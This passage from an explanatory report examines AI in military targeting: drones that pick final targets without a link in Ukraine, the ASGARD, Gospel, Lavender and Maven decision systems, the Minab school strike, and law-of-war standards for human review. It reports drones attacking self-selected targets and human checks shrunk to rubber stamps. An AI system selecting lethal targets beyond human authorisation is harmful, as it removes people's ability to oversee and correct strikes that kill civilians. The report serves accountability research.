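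An expiry time cancels the approval after a set period. Enemark lists limits on duration, area and type of target among the restrictions that people can program in advance. An expiry time would be useless in a nine-second approach, but it could help a lot when a drone is searching. If one vehicle a minute passes along the civilian road, cutting the search from 20 minutes to five lowers the chance of a wrongful attack from 64% to 23%. The shorter search would also give the drone less time to find a real target.

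Software on the drone could check again for people shortly before impact, without needing a link, and turn the drone away if it found any. But the cyclist would be only about three pixels wide when first visible, and a programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* warns that detection becomes unreliable at a few pixels. The camera would also miss anyone indoors.

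The software would then need a rule for which people should make the drone turn away. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told The Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a person, but not a soldier from a civilian. A drone that turned away whenever it detected anyone would spare the cyclist, but it would also spare the launcher whenever its crew stood beside it, so commanders would probably switch the check off. They would be more likely to keep a narrower rule that turned the drone away only if more people were visible than at approval, though a soldier stepping out of a truck would trigger that too.

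Another possibility is to move the supervisor closer to the drones. Enemark discusses "Loyal Wingman" drones, which would fly beside a crewed fighter jet. A short link between jet and drone is faster and harder to jam, but the US Air Force has imagined up to five drones per jet, and a pilot in combat may have no time to check what the drones are attacking.

### AI-assisted final approach in Ukraine

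By late 2026, drones that finish the approach after a person has chosen the target were in wide use in Ukraine. In November 2024, only a small proportion of the country's drones had such guidance, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies using a camera feed, and to 2026 for longer-range ones like the Hornet. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use for strikes. The ministry wants such technology on every front-line drone, so some evidently still lack it.

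Okunev (2026) spent several days with a Hornet crew for *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*. When the crew finds a military vehicle, the operator gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over it, and the drone follows the vehicle to impact even if the driver swerves. Launching a scarcer drone could take days of planning and target verification. Hornets are plentiful enough for crews to patrol roads and attack what they find, which means crews have to do much more of the verification on the screen.

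Reported gains in hit rate are large but come mostly from people with a stake in the technology. The head of one Ukrainian manufacturer told The Kyiv Independent that, in preliminary results, the company's software had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%. Kirichenko (2025) reports a rise from 30–50% to around 80%. These figures measure how often drones hit the chosen target, not how often the choice was right. If crews choose the wrong target in 10% of launches, and drones hit right and wrong targets equally often, raising the hit rate from 20% to 80% also raises the number of wrong targets hit from two to eight per 100 launches.

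Users have also reported failures. A drone pilot told Euromaidan Press in September 2025 that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with moving vehicles. Okunev's account suggests that the Hornet handles them better, but Militarnyi mentions that the drone has missed when its automatic lock didn't allow for small obstacles.

It is less clear how often drones choose targets for themselves. In Modern Ghana's article, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says the Hornet can select a truck or armoured vehicle without a connection to its pilot. Okunev's crew confirmed each target, and UNITED24 Media, citing the German newspaper BILD, describes an operator approving targets that the software highlights. Both accounts could be true if crews usually confirm targets but the drone can act alone when the link fails. The manufacturer declined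 to comment, and the Ukrainian army didn't reply.

Drones built to choose a final target without a communications link remain largely experimental. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a single test two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

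On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts concluded that nobody was controlling it, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The drone had a camera and a small computer but no antenna for contacting an operator. The experts believe someone programmed it to fly to the petrol station and then pick its own final target, such as a propane tank. This evidence comes from one side in the war, but reporters saw the computers inside two similar drones. The Insider adds that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. If so, the deaths didn't result from software mistaking people for a target, and a perfect confidence score for the tanks would not have prevented them.

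Ukraine's former defence minister said the country is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

### Athena AI and ASGARD

Other products support the decision before launch. Athena AI, an Australian decision aid, labels what appears in an operator's video. The Australian Army's experiments with a gunner's camera imitated these labels but didn't test the product's accuracy. Such labels could help an operator notice a person or a protected building before approving a strike. After the operator lost the link to the drone, they could help only if the drone carried the software and could act on its output.

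ASGARD is a much larger British programme that connects sensors, software and weapons. The British Army tested it in Estonia in May 2025. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025), by a group that campaigns against armed drones, quotes the official case at length. The Ministry of Defence wants to "double the lethality" of the army. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said a targeting process that once took hours or days now takes "seconds or minutes". In the exercise, AI helped identify targets, and the network passed them to a system for legal review, collateral damage estimates and the choice of weapon.

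The ministry says that a human remains in the loop. Officials suggested that this could change, and the i newspaper reported that the system could technically run without human oversight. In January 2026, the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for ASGARD over four years, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*.

Drone Wars UK objects that tanks on an open plain in an exercise are much easier to find than targets in a city. It also argues that people who decide at such speed rubber-stamp the software's output. Overton (2026) adds in *Autonomous military targeting* that the ministry does not record civilian harm. Without those records, nobody can check whether ASGARD's collateral damage estimates are accurate.

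Speed can also protect civilians, because a decision based on a one-minute-old picture is safer than one based on yesterday's. But ASGARD speeds up only the steps before launch. The DART 250, one of the drones in the Estonian exercise, has a range of 250 kilometres and flies at more than 400 km/h, so it could take up to 37 minutes to reach its target. Staff who approve a strike in one minute could take a few more minutes to check it without adding much to the total time. Checking the target again shortly before impact would protect civilians more, if the link to the drone still worked.

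## Gaza, Iraq and Iran: what is reported of systems in use

The software in Ukraine's drones and in ASGARD mostly picks out vehicles and other equipment. In Gaza, according to Israeli officers, software has also rated people. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used software to help choose thousands of targets. The Israeli and American militaries both say that people make the final decisions, but neither publishes much about how those decisions are made. Most of the detail comes from officers and officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. Outsiders can't check these accounts, and some sources may have had a motive to blame the software or to clear it.

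### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is a program from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. It searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that appear to belong to the enemy. It then recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to send them to forces in the field. The targets range from rocket launchers and command posts to the homes of suspected militants. Another program, Fire Factory, can then calculate the munitions, assign aircraft and propose a schedule.

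The Israeli military acknowledges the Gospel and praises its speed. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the military until 2023, compared its targeting division to a machine that generated 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021. Before that, the division had produced about 50 a year in Gaza. By a separate count, the Gospel produced only about 200 of the roughly 1,500 targets that Israel struck in the 2021 war. Both figures could be right if Kohavi's covers the whole division, which employs hundreds of people and uses the Gospel as one of several tools.

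In a 2023 statement on its website, the Israeli military said it wanted the Gospel's recommendation and a person's identification of the target to match completely. A match is reassuring only if analysts identify the target before they see the software's recommendation.

The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, found a more basic problem when it reviewed the 2021 war. The system had plenty of data on targets but lacked data on non-targets, because analysts had discarded the intelligence they examined and rejected. A program trained on few examples of harmless buildings will probably flag too many of them as targets. The institute's vice president hoped the military had since corrected this.

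### Lavender: two accounts

Lavender deals with individuals, and the dispute about it is much sharper. In April 2024, the Israeli news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call published testimony from six intelligence officers and shared it with The Guardian. The officers said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At one point it had listed as many as 37,000 men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

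One officer said that the number of people on the list changed all the time because it depended on where the military set the cut-off for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When the military defined the term broadly, the software began to flag police officers and civil-defence workers. The figure of 37,000 therefore depends on the military's definition as well as on evidence about the people listed.

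The officers said that the military approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found that Lavender had classified about 90% of them correctly. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, or between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names. This range assumes that the staff judged the sample correctly and that the cut-off did not change after the check. Lowering the cut-off would normally add people whom the software was more likely to have misclassified.

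The Israeli military rejected much of this account.

| Question | The officers' account | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that rates people and lists likely militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people whom forces may attack |
| Does AI identify militants? | Yes, with about 10% errors | No, the military uses no AI system that identifies or predicts who is a terrorist |
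| How do people review a name? | In about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target is male | Analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition |
| How many civilians may a strike kill? | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander | Staff assess every strike for proportionality |

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target said that he had "zero added-value as a human", apart from giving a stamp of approval. Another defended the practice, saying that nobody in wartime has time to investigate every low-ranking militant. The military's account and the officers' accounts may be less contradictory than they look, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. A directive can require an independent examination while a unit under pressure for more targets carries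 out a much shorter check.

### What later reporting changed

A week after the first articles, The Guardian described a talk that a colonel from Unit 8200 had given in 2023. The colonel explained how the unit used machine learning to find new militants by their similarity to known ones, ranked the results and chose a threshold. The colonel's account is hard to reconcile with the military's statement that it uses no AI to identify operatives. The colonel also said that people, not the software, made the decisions.

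In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike on ordinary fighters, whether or not software had proposed the target. Earlier reporting had made the high limits seem specific to Lavender. Commanders set the limit, though the software may have supplied the names.

The same New York Times investigation disputed an earlier claim about casualty estimates. In 2023, a senior Israeli military source had told The Guardian that an algorithm gave a "very accurate" measure of how many civilians remained in a building, shown as green, yellow or red. The investigation found that officers often relied instead on a crude model that estimated how many people were in a building from mobile-phone use in the wider neighbourhood. If half of a neighbourhood has fled but one family has taken in its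 relatives, the model's estimate for that family's building will fall even though more people are inside.

In April 2025, The New York Times also described an AI tool that analysed phone calls to help locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. Although the tool apparently helped to find the right man, the strikes that followed killed more than 125 civilians as well as Biari.

In 2026, Haaretz reported on internal military papers it had obtained about Server in the Sky, software aboard Hermes drones that detects and classifies targets and selects which information to pass to commanders or ground troops. According to Haaretz, the drones used it extensively over Gaza. The papers are better evidence that the system exists than anonymous testimony would be, but the published accounts don't describe how carefully anyone checked its output.

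### The arithmetic of a 20-second review

Suppose that officers had reviewed all 37,000 people on Lavender's list once.

| Time per person | Total time | Days for 20 officers working eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1.3 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 6,170 hours | 39 |

This illustrates the workload, not how reviews were done. The published accounts don't establish how many of the 37,000 names anyone reviewed, how many strikes followed, or whether other analysts had examined a name before it reached the officer with 20 seconds. The table does show that longer reviews were feasible over a war lasting many months, if commanders had assigned the staff and accepted the delay.

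The errors a review catches also depend on what the reviewer checks. Confirming that a target is male, for example, catches cases in which the software has followed a woman's phone. If one in ten of the 3,700 wrong names led to a woman, this check would remove about 370 and leave about 3,330 wrongly listed men.

Even a perfect identity check would not have prevented most of the civilian deaths that the limits allowed. Suppose a strike on one suspected militant will probably kill 15 civilians in his building, and there is a 10% chance that he is a civilian too. Using the earlier formula, expected civilian deaths are 15 + 0.1 × 1 = 15.1. Better identification could remove only the 0.1. It would still prevent attacks that had no military purpose, but the other 15 deaths follow from the limit and the decision to strike the man at home. Officers told +972 Magazine that a program called "Where's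 Daddy?" tracked suspects so that forces could strike them at home.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon initiative that began in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

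Maven combines information from satellites, drones, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can also identify which friendly unit is best placed to strike a target and propose the munitions and direction of attack. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, explained this at a Palantir conference in March 2026, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven can therefore help with detection, nomination and recommendation, three of the four outputs in the invented strike, while authorisation stays with a person.

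Much of the time saved comes from combining programs that used to be separate. KTVZ, an American television station, describes a demonstration in which Stanley said that staff had previously worked in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. In Maven, they can move a potential target into a queue for commanders to consider. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, and that the software condenses hours or days of work into minutes.

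Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could handle about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, or about one every 17 seconds. Three minutes of human review for each target would take 250 hours a day, which would require more than ten officers working around the clock. Manson believes the process has become so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding.

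Capacity differs from use, however. According to a White House tally, just over 13,000 targets were struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war, an average of about 340 a day. At that rate, reviewing each target for three minutes would take only 17 hours a day.

The public figures for Maven's accuracy are few and old. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. An average analyst in that test who always deferred to the software would have been much less accurate. The Pentagon has probably improved the system since, but nobody outside the department can say by how much.

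### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

In February 2024, American forces carried out dozens of strikes on Iranian-backed militias and forces aligned with the Iraqi government in Iraq and Syria. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*, a repost of a news report, calls him the first known civilian to die in a series of airstrikes that officials acknowledged carrying out with the help of AI.

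Weeks after the strikes, a senior American official said that AI had helped identify targets for them. Asked later, Central Command said that it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, a repost of an article from The Independent. Neither statement shows that software chose the place where al-Rawi died, misjudged it, or failed to detect him.

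If the second statement is true and Central Command could not tell whether AI had contributed, it either kept no record of AI use for each strike or could not find one. Without that record, investigators can't compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't, and no one can find out whether the software was at fault in a particular death.

A comparison over time is possible but much weaker. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's arrival made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The investigation concerns early use of the system in Somalia (see the Airwars version, *Maven's dawn*). The finding undercuts advocates' claims of a benefit, but it doesn't establish that the software caused the rise in deaths, because other things can change at the same time. For example, if the number of strikes doubled while deaths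 per strike fell by a quarter, total deaths would rise by half.

### AI in the war with Iran

American officials have been open about using AI against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that "a variety of advanced AI tools" were helping staff to sift data in seconds. He also said people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reporting that Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is unclear from the reports whether Claude found new targets, sorted an existing list or did something in between. In June, the news agency AFP reported that a legal briefing showed Grok, Elon Musk's AI tool, had also helped to guide strikes.

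The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of the software, out of concern about domestic surveillance and fully automated attacks. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to remove human oversight but would not let a company set conditions, and it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported in March that the leaders of the House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI on Iran.

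Language models can also put false claims into written intelligence. In spring 2026, a report that US Special Operations Command staff had written partly with AI wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Anonymous sources told CNN that aircraft were already in the air to intercept the ship when further investigation exposed the mistake. This is the clearest example in recent reporting of human checking that worked, but the mistake was caught very late, and the operation was against a single ship, which gave people a strong reason to check again.

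### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajaret Tayebe Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the attack to the United States. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of targeting a civilian object. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

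The United States had still not officially accepted responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Pentagon has investigated but, as of 23 October, had not published its findings or said when it would. The following account of the cause therefore relies on anonymous sources.

Their accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* cites an early New York Times report that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed the information to Central Command. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the relevant computer systems weren't connected to each other.

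Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, and Semafor's sources blamed people instead. In October, Bloomberg published a fuller account from people involved in the internal review. They said that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that Maven then included it among the recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the Bloomberg report and stresses that Bloomberg did not describe the software as ordering or carrying out the attack.

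These versions are consistent if the error began in the records and Maven carried it forward. In that case, AI would not have caused the error but would have helped turn it into a strike. It may also have made the error harder to notice, because a site on a newly generated list can look recently confirmed, though this is an inference. The evidence so far best supports the conclusion that outdated intelligence contributed to the strike and that AI probably did too, by recommending the site. The Pentagon has not confirmed either point.

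David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. His assessment is consistent with American policy and Bloomberg's account. If he is right, human authorisation did not prevent the strike on the school. An officer who compared Maven's recommendation with the target record would have found that they matched, because the recommendation drew on that record. Better image recognition would not have helped, just as it would not have helped with the outdated "barracks" entry.

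Comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the error, because the newer ones showed new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor also notes that a fair amount of public information pointed to a school. But reviewers with only the outdated file had little reason to doubt it, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison. If each comparison took ten minutes, checking 1,000 first-day targets would take 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for 20 analysts. The Minab target was a fixed building, hit on the opening day of a war whose start date the United States chose, so the time pressure of a moving launcher doesn't explain why nobody made the comparison.

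Bloomberg's sources also said that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site before the strike. The report linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. The specialists might have missed the school too, but looking for schools was the kind of work their team was meant to do.

The inquiry has moved slowly. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that the investigation had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. That review is the obvious way to find out who last confirmed the record and when. Lawmakers demanded the findings the same month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). On 13 October, Representative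 Jason Crow asked the Defense Secretary for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Software that compares new images with old ones could find walls and entrances like those at Minab. But a checking program that relied on the same database as the recommendation would repeat the database's errors.

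### The September 2026 hearing

The strike was part of the background to a hearing on military AI that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held on 16 September 2026. Its co-chairs, James McGovern and Chris Smith, hosted the hearing. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed decision-support systems among the technologies changing how armed forces behave and warned of "the erosion of meaningful human control".

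The five witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. According to Oliverio, witnesses told the members that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI informs. Human Rights Watch had made a broader case in June, in a briefing for talks at the United Nations. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes how armed forces are bringing AI into their choice of targets and type of force, and into their judgements about civilian harm.

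If Bloomberg's sources are right, the events at Minab lend some support to the witnesses' warning. But none of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon, Central Command or Palantir, so the members heard informed concern but had nobody to ask how long reviewers spent on each target or how often they rejected one. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

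### The records that would show whether review works

Together, these cases show that human review can fail. At Minab, people apparently approved a target that a newer image would have given them reason to question. In Gaza, if the officers' testimony is accurate, some reviews were too short to check the software's output at all. The cases don't show how often review fails, because reporters learn about strikes that went wrong but seldom about recommendations that an analyst rejected. They also don't show whether staff would have done better without the software. At Hawija and Mosul, people made the mistakes themselves, and the strikes killed many civilians.

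The easiest statistic for officials to publish would be the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject. On its own, it shows little about how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 50. The override rate is 5% either way, whichever 50 they reject. If they reject only wrong recommendations, they catch half of the errors. If they reject 50 at random, they catch about five errors, discard about 45 correct recommendations and let about 95 wrong ones through.

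To distinguish careful review from approval without scrutiny, investigators would need records that link each decision to what the reviewer saw and what turned out to be true. Armed forces keep most such records secret, if they keep them at all.

| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Whether AI contributed to each strike, and which version | Whether outcomes differ with and without it |
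| The screen as the authoriser saw it, with any score, warning or alternative | Whether the person had a reason to doubt the recommendation |
| The date and source of the intelligence behind each target | Whether an old record looked like a new finding |
| The time each reviewer spent, and the number of targets in that shift | Whether there was time for a real check |
| Every rejection or change, with the reason | Whether reviewers used independent evidence |
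| Each change to a cut-off or casualty limit, with the name of whoever made it | Who decided how much risk to accept |
| The result of each strike, next to the original score and casualty estimate | Whether the estimates were calibrated |
| A second, blind review of a random sample of approved and rejected targets | How many errors the first reviewers missed |

The blind review would be especially useful because it doesn't require a strike to have visibly gone wrong. A separate team would assess each sampled target from the original evidence and fresh images, without knowing the software's score or the first reviewer's decision. Sampling rejected objects would reveal missed targets, while sampling approved ones would show how many errors human reviewers miss.

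Armed forces have a good reason to keep individual scores and cut-offs secret, since an enemy could learn how to score below the cut-offs. Figures for a whole campaign, such as the median review time or the share of approvals that a blind review reversed, would reveal much less. A congressional committee could examine the secret scores and cut-offs in a closed session.

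## What the law and military policy require of the human decision

No treaty on the law of war mentions confidence scores. The main rules on uncertain targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its negotiators had in mind people who judged targets from maps, photographs and reports, but the same rules apply to an officer who relies on software. They cover what the officer must check and what to do when in doubt, but not how certain the officer has to be.

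### The doubt rule

Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 similarly requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that the enemy is not using normally civilian objects, such as houses and schools, for military purposes.

Taken literally, Article 50 would forbid almost every attack on a person, because some doubt nearly always remains. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

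The presumption also doesn't help civilians if the attacker has no doubt. The school in Minab was the kind of building Article 52 lists, but American records reportedly described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An overconfident score can also defeat the presumption, even when everyone intends to follow it. An officer who sees "launcher, 0.99" has little reason for doubt, whereas "launcher, 0.70; cargo truck, 0.20" would provide an obvious one.

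### Feasible precautions

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify the target. If they can choose between targets that offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians less. Britain interprets the duty to call off an unlawful attack as applying only to people who have the authority and the practical ability to stop it, which would exclude a drone operator whose link has failed.

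Britain and several other states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. What is feasible therefore depends partly on the available tools, so better technology can make the legal duty more demanding as well as easier to meet. If software can compare every planned target with a recent satellite image in a few minutes, a headquarters with that software will find it harder to justify skipping the comparison.

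### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The treaty mainly covers wars between states, so it did not govern the American-led campaign against ISIS.

Customary law fills much of this gap. It consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as legally binding, and it applies whether or not a state has joined a treaty. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, concluded that the duties to verify targets and take feasible precautions are customary in all armed conflicts. The United States and Israel both accept that distinction, proportionality and precautions bind them.

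The status of the doubt rule is less clear. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This is much closer to Article 50, but it still does not specify how strong the information has to be.

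### The reasonable commander

Courts judge commanders by what they could have known at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. Rendulic had believed Soviet troops were close behind the retreating German army. They were not, but the tribunal accepted that he could honestly have believed this from how the situation looked to him.

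An honest belief must also be reasonable. In 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. Its judges held that an attacker may target a person only if the available information makes it reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. To assess proportionality, they asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected.

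The reasonable commander standard draws on what competent officers know. They have long experience of unreliable informants and of vehicles that are hard to identify at dusk. Few have comparable experience of a classifier whose accuracy falls from 97% to 23% when the surroundings change, so it is unclear what a reasonable commander should know about such a classifier.

States and courts have also described the required certainty in different words.

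| Source | What it requires |
|---|---|
| British declaration, 1998 | No "substantial doubt" after an assessment of the available information |
| Galić judgment, 2003 | A reasonable belief that the person is a combatant |
| Israeli Supreme Court, 2006 | Thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activity |
| American policy for strikes outside active war zones, 2013 | "Near certainty" that the target is present and that no civilians will be harmed |
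| Pentagon's revised manual, 2023 | Information indicating that the target is a military objective |

The 2013 American policy was a political choice to go further than the law requires. The others are statements about the law, and none includes a percentage.

Some scholars argue that the required certainty should fall when waiting is dangerous or the target is important. A soldier under fire can't investigate as thoroughly as a planner with three days, so a fixed standard would be either impossible for the soldier to meet or too easy for the planner. The main objection is that a commander could use a target's value to justify attacking it when its status is in doubt, although distinction is supposed to protect civilians whatever the military advantage. Letting the available time affect the standard is easier to defend, because Article 57 already limits the duty to verify to what is feasible.

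### Could a score of 0.9 be enough?

A score of 0.9 measures confidence in a label, which is not enough by itself to authorise a strike. The officer also needs to know whether the score is calibrated for the conditions and whether the label establishes the target's legal status. In the earlier example of the man with a rifle, the score for the rifle was 0.95, but the chance that he was an armed member of the enemy force was only 19%.

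Suppose neither problem arises, and 90 of every 100 vehicles with this score are rocket launchers. Much then depends on whether anyone can still check. A second sensor might confirm 90% of launchers and wrongly confirm 10% of other vehicles as launchers, with errors independent of the first system's.

| For 100 vehicles that score 0.9 | Attack without the check | Attack only if the sensor confirms |
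|---|---|---|
| Launchers attacked | 90 | 81 |
| Other vehicles attacked | 10 | 1 |
| Launchers spared | 0 | 9 |

The check prevents nine of the ten wrongful attacks. A vehicle that fails it has an even chance of being a launcher. If the vehicle is parked and the second sensor is already overhead, an officer who attacks without checking has probably not done everything feasible to verify the target. If the vehicle seems about to fire rockets at a town and no other sensor can reach it in time, 0.9 may be the best estimate available, and attacking could well be reasonable. Whether a score of 0.9 is enough for a lawful attack can therefore depend on whether a further check is feasible.

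States have never agreed on a numerical threshold, partly because the right amount of checking depends on the circumstances. Commanders have also traditionally had no calibrated probabilities to compare with a threshold, so they could not have applied one. The political problem may be greater still. Agreeing to a threshold of 0.9 would mean openly accepting that up to one in ten attacks might hit the wrong target, which few governments would want to do. Commanders might also treat the number as permission to strike, as critics say they did with casualty cut-offs.

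But even without an official number, the software needs a cut-off, and someone has to choose it. A force could set a minimum score as policy, forbid anyone from acting on the software's label below that score, and still require every other check above it. This would make the choice of cut-off visible without treating the score as proof.

### When relying on software is reasonable

The most detailed guidance on this question comes from the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025). The ICRC accepts that commanders may use decision support and that it could reduce civilian harm, for example by recognising protective emblems or warning forces that civilians are nearby. Its central condition is that a person must decide whether an attack is lawful. *Outsourcing humanity* (2025), from the ICRC's law and policy blog, explains that this is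 because the law places its obligations on people, and on the states and armed groups they represent.

The ICRC recommends that users know how the system produces its outputs and where it fails, so that the person's decision is more than a "rubber stamp". Developers should record the limits of their testing and tell users about them, including whether they tested the system only in simulations. An officer who knows that a classifier was never trained or tested on snowy scenes, for example, has a reason to distrust its labels in snow. Developers should also retest the system whenever its use changes.

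Users should also compare the output with all other reasonably available information and never make it the sole basis for a legal assessment. This comparison helps only if the other information is independent. Checking Maven's recommendation of the Minab site against the record it was based on would have revealed nothing. In air defence, there may be no second source. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide might have only its own radar and the lack of a transponder reply to go on, so a strict ban on relying on a single system could prevent the crew from defending itself. The legal duty is narrower than the recommendation because it covers only what is feasible.

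The third requirement is time. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing down at certain points so that people can think. Time pressure is a better excuse when the enemy causes it, as when a missile is approaching. A headquarters that gives one officer 1,000 targets to review in a day has created the pressure itself. It would find it hard to argue that longer reviews were not feasible when it could have approved fewer strikes or assigned more staff.

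Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states that have joined the Protocol to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The ICRC argues that these reviews must include decision-support software that affects how forces use a weapon, and that reviewers should consider automation bias as well as technical faults. A legal review can't establish that any particular strike is lawful, but it could find, before anyone relies on the system, that a planned 20 seconds of human review is too short.

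These recommendations are the ICRC's views and are not binding. They still help in judging whether an officer acted reasonably, because an officer who had time but ignored the system's known limits and checked no other source would find it difficult to defend the decision.

### Responsibility for a good-faith mistake

If an authoriser approves a strike honestly believing that the target is a launcher, and it turns out to be a school bus, the legal consequences depend on what the authoriser knew and how carefully they acted.

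| What the authoriser believed | Did the attack break the targeting rules? | Is the authoriser guilty of a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly and reasonably thought the target was lawful | Usually not | No |
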